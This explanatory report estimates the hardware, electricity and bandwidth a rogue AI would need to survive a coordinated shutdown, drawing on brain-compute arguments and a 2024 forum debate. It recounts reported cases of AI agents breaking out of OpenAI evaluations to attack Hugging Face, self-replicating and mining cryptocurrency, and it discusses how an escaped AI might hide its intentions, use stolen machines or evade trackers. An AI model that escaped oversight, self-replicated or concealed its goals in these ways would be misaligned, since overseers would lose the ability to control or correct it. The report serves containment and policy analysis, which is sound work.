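# How much computing power, electricity and bandwidth a rogue AI would need to survive a shutdown

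## What the question is and why the smallest sufficient supplier matters

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and against the intent of its developers and users. It runs on physical machines, which need electricity, spare parts and, for most purposes, a network connection. Companies sell all of these, so if an AI escaped control, governments could ask cloud companies and chip makers to withhold hardware, utilities to cut the power, and network operators to drop the traffic. The companies and governments that agree to do so form a shutdown coalition. A defecting supplier is a party that, knowingly or not, keeps serving the AI while the others refuse.

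Whether such a coalition can work depends largely on the AI's footprint, meaning the hardware, electricity and network capacity it uses for a given purpose. An AI can survive as the customer of one small company if it needs only one machine, but not if it needs a hundred thousand chips, because few sites are that large and they are easy to notice.

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, DW reported. The bill followed an incident in which AI agents (systems that use tools and take actions with little human supervision) broke out of a test at OpenAI and into another company's systems. The bill would allow federal authorities to halt AI models, according to Lieu's office. But a US statute can bind at most the suppliers within reach of US law, so the difficulty lies with suppliers outside it.

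### Why one defector can be enough

A rogue AI needs only one willing supplier to survive a shutdown. Economists call this a weakest-link problem and often illustrate it with a dike around a low island, where the sea comes in at the lowest stretch however high the rest is. Most joint efforts still work when a few participants don't do their part. If nine in ten factories stop polluting a river, for example, the river gets most of the benefit.

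A supplier that breaks with a coalition refusing to serve a rogue AI can provide only the capacity it has. The coalition therefore fails if one defector has enough spare capacity for the AI's purpose. Suppose ninety-nine of a hundred hosting companies refuse service and the last has 500 idle chips. The coalition fails if the AI needs eight chips, but it holds if the AI needs 10,000, at least against that purpose.

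Spare capacity has to cover computing power, electricity and bandwidth together. A hosting company with idle chips still buys electricity from a utility and bandwidth from a carrier, and if the utility belongs to the coalition, the chips lose power. The company is a sufficient defector only if it has its own generator and its own link, or if its utility and carrier also defect or do not know that they are supplying the AI. Several small defectors could pool their chips, but only if the links between them are fast enough for the work. The more suppliers there are, the more likely it is that at least one defects.

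*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure on which an advanced AI depends: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power. Gruetzemacher argues that an AI needs all five to function globally but can survive in one locality or region with only some of them. This difference affects how much harm a shutdown would do. For minor incidents, Gruetzemacher proposes measures limited to a single facility. For more serious ones, governments would deny the AI computing power, break up networks and coordinate internationally, which works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. In the worst case, they would switch off power and production, and billions of people would probably suffer from disrupted medical care, food and water. The smaller the supplier an AI needs to survive, the more likely it is that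 denying it hardware and network access will not be enough and that governments will have to decide whether to shut down the grid.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, says that preventing people from running a dangerous model could become effectively impossible if the model fits on a cluster that nobody monitors. The paper considers it very likely that such a model would fit, given how small the leading models are. It also grants that some AIs able to sustain themselves could spread widely and remain far from capable of large-scale harm.

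### Four states of a rogue AI

The word "purpose" in the rule covers very different things, and people who disagree about rogue AI often have different ones in mind.

The least demanding state is storage. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produced, and a disk can hold them while drawing almost no power. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at the usual precision, which fits on a memory stick. A stored AI cannot reason, send a message or react to a search, but it matters because someone could start it later. In discussing containment, Gruetzemacher warns that governments will be back where they started if they restore services before eliminating the threat.

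An AI keeps running as long as at least one machine executes its existing model, even if the model doesn't become more capable. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran a 27-billion-parameter model on a single A100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. A running AI can do whatever it could do before its escape, such as writing software or corresponding with people, at the speed the machine allows.

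A rogue AI keeps improving when it raises its own capability through further training or research. The resources this takes depend on how large a change it attempts. A small adjustment to existing weights may take a few chips for a few hours, while training a successor from scratch can occupy the largest data centres in the world.

Finally, an AI acts at scale when it runs enough copies, fast enough, to affect the world the way a large organisation or a state can. One copy that does the work of one quick employee falls well short of this, but ten thousand copies might be enough.

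An AI would not have to go through these states in order. A large population of copies could act at scale without any of them becoming more capable, and a single copy could spend all its time on research. But an AI that merely keeps running might use the time to get the hardware it needs for the other states, and the two main views on the subject differ on how likely that is.

### Terms for models and hardware

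Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which Air and colleagues also tested, can illustrate most of the vocabulary. It is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. The "122B" stands for 122 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Almost all parameters are weights, and people use the two words interchangeably. At the common precision of 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the model is a 244-gigabyte file, and anyone who has that file can run it.

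A model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word, so a 450-word page is about 600 tokens. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, one token after another. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter used. This model is a mixture-of-experts, a design that stores many parameters but uses only a fraction of them for each token. It uses 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters at a time, which is what "A10B" means, so each token takes about 20 billion operations instead of the 244 billion needed to use them all. The machine must still have room for all 122 billion parameters.

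Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes it somewhat less accurate. The same model takes up 122 gigabytes at 8 bits and 61 gigabytes at 4 bits. Air and colleagues ran the model on two Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Two such chips cannot hold the 16-bit file, so the experiment almost certainly used a quantised version.

Training, which sets the parameters, takes far more computation than inference. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter for every token of training text. A model with 10 billion active parameters trained on, say, 10 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10²³ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits and in practice sustains perhaps 40 per cent of that, so one chip would need about 47 years. The same chip can do the arithmetic for a single token of output in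 well under a thousandth of a second.

The H100 is a GPU, a type of chip first developed for computer graphics that also suits AI. A GPU server is one machine that typically holds eight such data-centre chips. Eight H100s give it 640 gigabytes of fast memory. Because many kinds of chip are in use, analysts often convert computing power into H100-equivalents. A chip that calculates twice as fast as an H100 counts as two, and an A100 counts as roughly a third. The unit can mislead at the small end of the range because it leaves out memory. The A100 that Air and colleagues used has the same 80 gigabytes as an H100, and an AI with one or two chips may well run out of memory before computing power.

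### What AI systems could do by late 2026

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), a scientific assessment with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, concluded that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible. AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. On longer tasks they failed, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Persistence, meaning continued operation despite attempts at shutdown, had appeared only in certain laboratory settings. Models could not reliably get past practical hurdles such as the identity checks required for access to cloud computing. The report added that the length of tasks agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

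Parts of this were soon out of date. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September that agents could complete tasks that would take human experts days, as Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Two working days are 32 times half an hour, an increase that would take nearly three years at one doubling every seven months. Some of the difference must come from the measure used, since the February figure concerned tasks that agents finish reliably, but it is hard to say how much. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

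In May, Air and colleagues showed in a laboratory that open-weight models could set up working copies of themselves on other machines when told to, though the targets were deliberately easy and without defences. The 27-billion-parameter model succeeded in 33 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse. Anthropic's models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the same task with the Qwen weights to copy. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81 per cent. These results don't show whether a model would copy itself unprompted, or whether a copy would last on a machine whose owner was looking for it.

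In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in those months could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness to increase substantially within months.

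The best-known case followed between May and July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026) that agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also compromised parts of the systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, an investigation by METR and the research group Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Booth wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that observers regarded the incident as the first real-world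 loss of control, though its immediate consequences were limited.

Yoshua Bengio chaired the February report, which named three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and an environment that gives the opportunity. He also co-chairs the UN panel, and in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he said that all three had now come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

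The incident is weaker evidence about a shutdown coalition's prospects than its fame suggests. The agents belonged to OpenAI's own training and evaluation runs, so the company that had to stop them had also started them. A coalition would face an AI on the machines of someone who will not switch it off, and none of these tests and incidents put an AI in that position. Khaleej Times' *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026) reports a smaller incident in March, when developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found one of their models trying to mine cryptocurrency on its own initiative, after it had connected to an outside server without authorisation. An AI that earns money can pay a supplier, which gives the supplier a reason to defect from the coalition.

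The February verdict is out of date on how long agents can work, and partly out of date on copying. No one has yet tested how long an AI would last against suppliers trying to cut it off. This report starts from the point where a rogue AI already has its weights on a machine outside its developer's control. It doesn't cover how they got there, which is a matter of security at AI companies, except for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The remaining questions are how much hardware, power and network capacity the AI then needs, and who could supply them.

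## The view that one small machine is enough

Some researchers think a coalition trying to shut down a capable rogue AI would have little chance, because an AI as able as a great scientist could run on hardware that ordinary people own. Steven Byrnes used the human brain to argue for this hardware claim in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue on the companion website to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a clever AI would have escaped before anyone tried to switch it off.

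Byrnes gives a 75 per cent probability that a January 2023 gaming PC with one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at human speed. By AGI he means an AI that can invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. He gives 85 per cent to the weaker claim that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 will run an AGI at a minimum of a fifth of human speed. Both figures assume that people have known how to build such an AI for about three years and have used that time to make it efficient.

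Nvidia had apparently sold about 130,000 of these cards by then, mostly to individuals. If one card is enough, Byrnes writes, the technology will be "abundant and ungovernable" unless governments resort to something like totalitarian surveillance. The amount of computing power needed also affects whether an AI could do without people. He imagines one server, a solar cell and a remotely controlled robot that builds more robots from salvaged car parts. This would not work if each robot needed 10,000 high-end chips to control it.

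One reply is that responsible owners of large data centres could keep small rogue AIs in check, because a large data centre will always run a smarter AI than a gaming PC can. Byrnes doubts that they would, pointing out that powerful governments and research institutions have not managed to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. He thinks an AI's ability to cause a catastrophe depends mainly on how capable it is in absolute terms, and that one or a few AIs at von Neumann's level would probably be capable enough.

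### From the brain to a gaming card

Byrnes argues that a brain's worth of computation is enough for human-level intelligence, given an algorithm as good as the brain's. He is sceptical of the view that AI will need far less because evolution hardly selected for writing code, and thinks that leaving out functions such as smell would save perhaps half the computation. He also doubts that AI will need far more for a long time because evolution has had so long to fine-tune the brain. He thinks a small team could work out the necessary fine-tuning by trial and error.

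Neurons send electrical pulses called spikes to other neurons through junctions called synapses. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that each passes on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and that a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each spike. Multiplying these ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Byrnes argues for the low end. He traces the figure of 10¹⁵ synapses partly to an unexplained number in a talk, and he reads the evidence on firing rates as closer to 0.1 spikes a second than to 1. He counts one operation per spike because he finds plausible a model of cortical neurons in which the computation is "basically just some ANDs and ORs". These assumptions give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second. He uses the higher number, which is slightly more than the 8.3 × 10¹³ that an RTX 4090 performs.

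Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ very conservative, because programmers could write the brain's algorithm directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons. A laptop multiplies two numbers almost instantly, but it takes far longer if it simulates every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes would cut the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100, though he admits that he has no justification for the number. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Programmers struggled to imitate it perfectly on a 3,000-megahertz PC, but in the 1990s people had played the same games with rougher imitations on 25-megahertz PCs. The rougher imitations ran on processors about 120 times slower, though nobody knows whether a brain's computation could be reduced by a similar factor.

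The machine also has to store the AI's knowledge. Byrnes bases his estimate of its size on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020. He guesses that engineers could compress GPT-3 to 100 gigabytes, and that it would still contain about 100 times as much vocabulary, grammar and general knowledge as any person has. One person's knowledge of this kind would then take up 1 gigabyte, or roughly 10 billion bits. He assigns it to about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so the whole cortex would hold 10 gigabytes, or about 100 billion bits. A person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate nearly as much.

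That is only a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which surprised Byrnes. His explanation is that synapses calculate as well as store, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. He thinks hundreds of thousands of small patches in the part of the brain that handles vision each have to learn separately how to detect an edge. An image-recognition program stores its edge detector once and applies it everywhere.

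The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second from memory, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely enough for human-speed thought, and he doubts that an AI would need to read everything each time. People seem not to use most of what they know at any moment. For example, they often fail to notice that a painting resembles an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing. Mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3.5-122B-A10B already work a little like this, using only some of their parameters for each token.

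Electricity hardly worries him. A brain runs on about 20 watts. If a chip needed 1,000 times as much power to do the same thinking, it would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling. An RTX 4090 draws about 450 watts, so his main estimate implies a bill of about five cents an hour. An AI could afford either bill, but it might not be able to get the power delivered. Twenty kilowatts around the clock is about what sixteen average American homes use.

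### What Byrnes corrected

In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit on what a brain stores from 10 gigabytes to 100, or about a trillion bits, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, an American who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books might compress to about 3 gigabytes, but Peek also memorised telephone directories, which are harder to compress. Byrnes did not change his probabilities, because he had already allowed for errors of that size.

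The change matters more than he suggests. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, easily enough for 10 gigabytes but far too little for 100. A gaming PC could keep the rest in its much slower ordinary memory, so the claim that one PC is enough now depends on his argument that most knowledge is dormant.

Byrnes had also counted only what a brain knows and left out the spare capacity it needs to learn more. He now pictures most of that capacity as a running record of a great many unlikely guesses about the world, which the brain keeps in case evidence builds up for one of them. Once a model has finished training, engineers can discard the record and compress the useful part into a much smaller model. But Byrnes expects any real AGI to keep learning while it runs, so it could not discard the whole record. He guesses that the record plays a part in less than 1 per cent of the brain's activity,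 so a compact store would be enough for the rest.

### The dispute over memory

Most of the technical criticism in the comments is about memory. One commenter accepted the estimate of 10¹⁴ spikes a second but denied that a gaming card could keep up. Graphics cards reach their advertised speeds when they multiply large, dense grids of numbers, but the brain's wiring is sparse. A dense version of it would consist mostly of zeros, and the commenter estimated that running it would take 10¹⁷ operations a second. A single copy of a brain-like network also gives the chip too little to do with each number it fetches. The network needs about one byte from memory for every operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10¹² bytes a second, so running the network would take about 100 cards.

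AI chips generally have this imbalance. A commenter on *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* explained that a flat chip's capacity for arithmetic grows with its area, but its connections grow only with the length of its edge. A company with many customers can fetch each weight once and use it for many requests at once. A lone rogue AI has that advantage only if it works on many tasks simultaneously.

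Byrnes answered that an AI could store the same knowledge far more compactly than a brain does, and so have less to fetch. The commenter replied that compactness requires more computation, because a compressed network uses all its parameters at every step while a less compact one looks up only what it needs. If so, the brain should get much more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does, and Byrnes finds no sign of this. He estimates that a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations. A tenth of the cortex would perform ten times as many, 3 × 10¹², in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought. By the commenter's own figures, the two use roughly the same number of operations, but the brain learns from perhaps a hundredth of the text.

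A human thought and a pass through GPT-3 are so different that comparing them gives only weak evidence. Still, language models show that a compact design can run on modest bandwidth. At 1,000 gigabytes a second, a chip with enough memory could read a 100-gigabyte model ten times a second and so produce ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk. One hundred cards is a fair estimate for a network wired like a brain, but an equally intelligent AI with a different design might need fewer.

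Another commenter, a computer engineer who works on chips for running AI models, counted every synapse as a stored weight. He estimated that 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, updated 1,000 times a second, would need 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Seventeen H100s could do that at their peak speed, but he allowed up to 48 because real performance would be lower. At one byte per connection, however, the weights would fill 68 terabytes, and 48 H100s hold less than 4. He therefore multiplied the number of chips by 20, to 960, and estimated that they would cost $24 million, or perhaps $50 million with the rest of the equipment.

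Byrnes replied that counting synapses probably overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000, because many synapses may work together as one connection. He added that existing models handle speech, images, language and movement with 100 to 100,000 times less memory than 68 terabytes. The engineer then conceded that an AI probably would not need 68 terabytes, though he still thought one gaming card was too small. His remaining argument was that processors working in parallel each need their own copy of a repeated algorithm. This is weak as an argument about total memory, because graphics cards routinely apply one stored filter to every patch of an image.

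Another reader objected that Byrnes had assumed his conclusion. By using GPT-3 as the measure of human knowledge, he took for granted that a model of that size already stores everything human-level language requires. The objection was good in 2023 but is weaker now, because models with fewer parameters than GPT-3, including the Qwen model, are far better at language.

The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known online as Davidad, estimated that matching the brain takes about 1,000 operations per synapse per second instead of one, or 10¹⁷ operations per second in total. His estimate included learning, and he said it would be much lower for inference alone. Much of the dispute over the brain is about whether to count learning. An AI that only has to keep running can do without much of what a brain uses to learn.

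Jacob Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, gives figures that fall between the extremes. He estimates that the brain has about 10 terabytes of capacity and performs 10¹⁴ sparse operations a second, equivalent to perhaps 10¹⁶ dense ones. A high-end GPU, by his count, has 100 gigabytes of memory and can perform 10¹⁵ dense operations a second, but only about 10¹² memory operations. Matching the brain would therefore take ten such GPUs for arithmetic, and about 100 for either capacity or memory traffic.

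| Estimate for one human-level AI | What sets the limit | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, original | 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10 GB | 1 gaming card |
| Byrnes, corrected | up to 100 GB | 1 gaming PC, if most knowledge can sit in slower memory |
| Commenter on bandwidth | 10¹⁴ bytes a second | about 100 gaming cards |
| Cannell | 10 TB, 10¹⁴ memory operations a second | about 100 data-centre GPUs |
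| Commenter counting synapses | 68 TB | about 960 data-centre GPUs |

In early 2023, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a higher estimate of the required processing speed than any of these. The median of 108 forecasters was that an AI on a par with humans would need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 300 H100s at peak speed, five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes found little reasoning behind the number and suspected that many forecasters expected no important new algorithms.

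His figure of one card is possible but optimistic, because it relies on the favourable end of several uncertain ranges and his own correction leaves no margin on memory. An estimate between a few GPUs and a hundred is easier to defend. But even the critics' numbers do not require one of the world's largest data centres, and the engineer called his 960 GPUs "a drop in the bucket" for AI companies. Rules on hardware might miss an AI of this size. According to *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, a post from May 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has suggested restricting chips made with 28-nanometre or finer processes, or hardware that performs at least 15,840 trillion operations a second. That is about the speed of sixteen H100s, and more than 150 times what Byrnes thinks a human-level AI needs. A speed limit at that level would not cover gaming cards,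 though a limit on the manufacturing process would.

### "Can we just pull the plug?"

In *Can we just pull the plug?*, Yudkowsky and Soares begin by arguing that the most powerful AIs run in corporate data centres, and that companies are reluctant to switch off what earns them money. They write that developers who caught models planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each case, for instance that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. If companies keep reacting this way, the only thing preventing an escape is that the models are not yet good enough at it.

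An AI smarter than humans would also have good reason to hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that by the time its operators noticed, it could already have moved to a rogue state's data centre, worked out how to run "much smaller and more efficient copies on stolen computers", or found other computers that people would not turn off. It would know its weak points better than its opponents did, and would plan around them.

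The argument is stronger partly because the AI needs only one of these routes to work. But how small the AI would have to be depends on the route. It would not have to be small at all if a state hosted it, but it would have to shrink a great deal to run on stolen computers. Yudkowsky and Soares give no figure for how much.

In a discussion that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky went further, saying that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he would not be surprised if human engineers managed it on a home computer from 1995 after a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes found no written justification for either claim. He notes that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspects is too little to hold the knowledge needed to deal with a complicated world.

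Yudkowsky is confident because he believes the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Cannell disputes that engineers could recover anything close to this factor. A millionfold saving would leave about one electronvolt for each synaptic operation, which he considers too little for ordinary computation to be reliable. He also doubts that much better software remains to be found, since evolution and AI researchers have both searched widely and arrived at neural networks. He points out that programmers soon learned to get the most out of each generation of games hardware, but that none of them will ever run a modern game engine on an Atari 2600.

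A rogue AI does not need the millionfold improvement that Cannell convincingly argues against. Byrnes calculates that it could be a thousand times less efficient than a brain and still cost $2 an hour in electricity. Cannell was arguing against a sudden explosion of intelligence, and by his own figures for the brain, a human-level AI would run on about 100 chips.

### What is possible and what an escaped AI has

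All the brain-based estimates describe an AI that nobody has built. Byrnes is quite confident that an AI of von Neumann's ability requires important new ideas, and his estimate assumes people have already found them and spent years improving efficiency. The first possible error he lists is that researchers will miss a principle the brain uses and make up for it with scale. In that case, human-level AI could need thousands of times more hardware than he expects, even though the brain shows that less is possible.

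An AI that escapes today needs enough memory for its existing weights, however little a brain would need. Quantisation can shrink those weights several times over. Beyond that, the AI could train a smaller model to imitate it, which takes computing power and usually loses some ability, or look for a fundamentally better algorithm, which would take a research programme. Until one of these succeeds, it has to find a host for the model it already has. A coalition might therefore have some time while the AI is still too large for most hosts.

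An AI that hides its intentions could avoid that delay. It might do the research inside a developer's data centre, on the developer's chips, and leave only when it has a small version ready. This would be much harder than escaping, because the AI would have to be a first-rate researcher and keep a long project secret from the people who run the machines.

Less capable models already fit on one small machine. Air and colleagues, for example, ran one on a single chip. How large a machine an existing AI would need depends on how capable a model it has to run there, and the example of the brain does not show how capable that model must be.

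## The view that bare survival is not enough to be dangerous

A rogue AI could last for years on a few scattered machines and still do little harm. Lawful AIs with far more hardware would outnumber it, newer models would surpass it, and trying to catch up would make it easier to find. If this is right, a shutdown coalition can tolerate a few surviving copies as long as it keeps them from growing.

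The best-known debate about this took place in 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, warned that people were neglecting AIs that copy themselves to new machines, fund themselves and adapt to avoid shutdown. The people who replied also take the dangers of AI seriously, but several thought he was worried about the wrong thing.

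### The 2024 exchange

Segerie, who worked at an AI safety centre in Paris, argued that an AI's copies would multiply exponentially if each earned more than the rent on its GPU, say $1 an hour, because the profits could pay for GPUs to run more copies. He expected the growth to level off, but thought the AI would then resemble an endemic virus, able to spread again from any one place where it persisted. He gave a 60 per cent probability that an AI able to hide and resist shutdown would start a gradual and irreversible loss of control.

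Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, did not find this threat compelling. He argued that a rogue AI would operate at the fringes of society and constantly have to evade people trying to find it. To stay relevant, it would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. If it grew large enough to spend large sums of money, it would also have to fool the police. Ngo granted that a superintelligence could do all of this, so his argument covers only AIs of roughly human ability or slightly above. He worried more about the millions of AIs that people would deploy deliberately, some of them on sensitive tasks such as AI research. Those AIs might also have harmful goals, and they would have permission to use their owners' hardware.

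Hjalmar Wijk, who works on threat modelling at METR, defended a narrower claim than Segerie's. He thought that even a concerted worldwide effort might fail to shut down every rogue AI of about human level in a world like that of 2024. Such an AI would have to get chips, set them up and avoid the people looking for it, none of which he thought required superhuman ability. Nobody kept track of most chips, sellers asked few questions, and a machine that only runs a model draws too little power to stand out. If the United States and its allies confiscated chips, other countries might keep laxer rules. He added that governments have struggled to eliminate insurgencies and hacker networks, even with great effort.

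Wijk also conceded most of the points that mattered to Ngo. He thought the world could shut rogue AIs out of most of the chip supply, and that their position would get worse as manufacturers and governments handled new chips more carefully. He did not claim that they could obtain 5 per cent of all GPUs, or as many as a well-resourced company has. He also did not think that the skills needed to survive would be enough to cause significant damage. So the two largely agreed that rogue AIs might be hard to eradicate and would probably stay small. They still disagreed about whether a small population could become dangerous later.

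### Competition with lawful AI

An AI that stops improving falls behind quickly. If the length of tasks agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, an AI that escaped and never improved would, after two years, be competing with lawful agents that can complete tasks about eleven times as long as it can.

Ngo compared worrying about rogue AIs to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme during an imagined race between the United States and China to build a weapon far more destructive than nuclear bombs. North Korea would always be the smaller problem, he argued, and if the two powers found the will to stop racing, they could easily deal with it too. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because North Korea has built nuclear weapons despite decades of pressure from much stronger states, and one of those weapons can destroy a city however many other countries have.

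Another participant argued that a rogue AI would struggle to make money. Companies will run money-making agents too, and competition between them will push the price of AI work down towards the cost of the computing power. A rogue AI would probably pay more than they do for its chips, because it would be a small customer with something to hide, and it would then lose money on every hour of work it sold. The exponential growth Segerie describes depends on a profit margin that competition would remove.

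This is a good argument about an AI that earns its money legally, but it doesn't apply to one that steals money or computing power. Ngo agreed that crime would be hard to prevent, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop the AI from spending the proceeds on chips. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubted this because governments would have to control the sale and rental of ordinary eight-chip servers. One reader said he had rented three of them the week before without an identity check.

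An AI that escaped would also lose its position. In a separate LessWrong discussion about off switches, a commenter pointed out that an AI has only the authority that people delegate to it. A bank that no longer trusts the model approving its loans can switch to another one, even if copies of the old model survive elsewhere. Those copies could still assess loans, but nobody would act on their decisions. A rogue AI would need people willing to use their own authority on its behalf, and it might persuade some by deceiving, paying or blackmailing them.

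Segerie did not think the AI would have to match the companies' research by itself. Open-source developers keep publishing ways to shrink models and run them on cheaper hardware, which a rogue AI could use. Another participant suggested that a good hacker could steal the companies' progress. Both would narrow the gap, but a stolen or downloaded successor would be a different model, and the AI could not be sure the successor shared its goals.

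The gap between rogue AIs and the leading developers also matters less if those developers stop. Greenblatt worried mainly about a world in which companies and governments slow AI development because it has become too dangerous. A rogue AI would be harder to trace than a human research project because it does its own work and needs no employees. He guessed that having quite powerful AIs at large might make a serious attempt to slow down 20 per cent less likely to work. Ngo answered that a world able to pause AI development could also easily throttle rogue AIs. Greenblatt thought this was probably true, putting the likelihood at perhaps 60 per cent, but did not find that reassuring enough.

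Ngo's answer is convincing for large projects, since inspectors enforcing a pause would already be looking for big training runs. It is less convincing for an AI working on small improvements with eight chips, which those inspectors could easily miss.

### Growth and exposure

Ngo mainly argued that rogue AIs become easier to detect and shut down as they do more work. At $1 per chip an hour, a server with eight chips costs about $70,000 a year, which many small firms could spend without attracting attention. A thousand of these servers cost $70 million a year, and somebody has to sign the leases and explain where the money comes from. Ngo thought that AIs spending millions of dollars would in effect be large criminal organisations, and that the authorities would have many ways to catch them.

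Payment companies could help cut off a rogue AI's access to rented servers. In a discussion about whether Amazon would remove a rogue AI from its cloud, several people doubted that a hosting company would turn away a customer who paid its bills and broke no law. One of them replied that persuading Visa and Mastercard would be enough. App stores and websites already remove sexual material because payment companies don't want to be associated with it. A coalition that included the payment networks could therefore pressure many hosting companies at once, though not a supplier that accepts other forms of payment.

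METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) offers some evidence that scale makes hiding harder, which fits Ngo's argument. It concluded that the agents METR had examined inside AI companies could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company. However, a government looking for an AI on other people's computers, many of them abroad, would have a much harder job than a company that can read every log on its own machines and switch off whatever it likes.

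The argument also assumes that people would search for rogue AIs. One participant in the 2024 thread put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at about 60 per cent. He knew of no law in any country that banned such AIs, and he thought that dozens of governments would have to cooperate. If rogue AIs behaved like small, honest companies, people might see no reason to act, and those who warned of danger would have only theoretical arguments. Since then, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face has led to a Senate inquiry and the AI Kill Switch Act. Politicians evidently react when an AI breaks into other companies' systems, but a quiet one might not alarm them.

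Growth would help the AI as well as expose it. Greenblatt pointed out that it would command a vast amount of skilled labour, which no criminal organisation has ever had, but he did not know whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI labour. Wijk imagined dozens or hundreds of separate groups, each with its own security, so that finding one would not lead to the others. But the AI would then lose much of the benefit of its size, because groups that avoid contact cannot pool their chips to train a better model or to run one too large for any single group.

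### Tracking the large clusters

Governments would have a simpler task if a dangerous AI needed many chips. The commenter who wrote about delegated authority estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, ran on about 128 H100s. He guessed that human-level performance might need 1,000 and superhuman performance between 2,000 and 100,000. He allowed for the high end because a model's ability seems to rise with the logarithm of computing power, so each equal gain in ability requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor.

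He also thought that home internet connections were far too slow for scattered machines to substitute for a cluster. If so, governments could register every cluster large enough to run a dangerous model, record what each one runs, and bar an escaped model from all of them. Manufacturers could also sell ordinary retail chips without the parts that let many chips work together at high speed. He didn't expect the register to slow lawful AI development at all.

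His estimates now look too high, at least for existing models. The Qwen model that Air and colleagues ran on two H100s in 2026 is better at programming than GPT-4 was. The logarithmic relationship also applies mainly to training. Under a widely used rule for efficient training, a model's size grows only with the square root of the computing power used to train it, so a hundred times as much computing power produces a model about ten times as large. A superhuman AI might therefore run on a much smaller cluster than the enormous one needed to train it.

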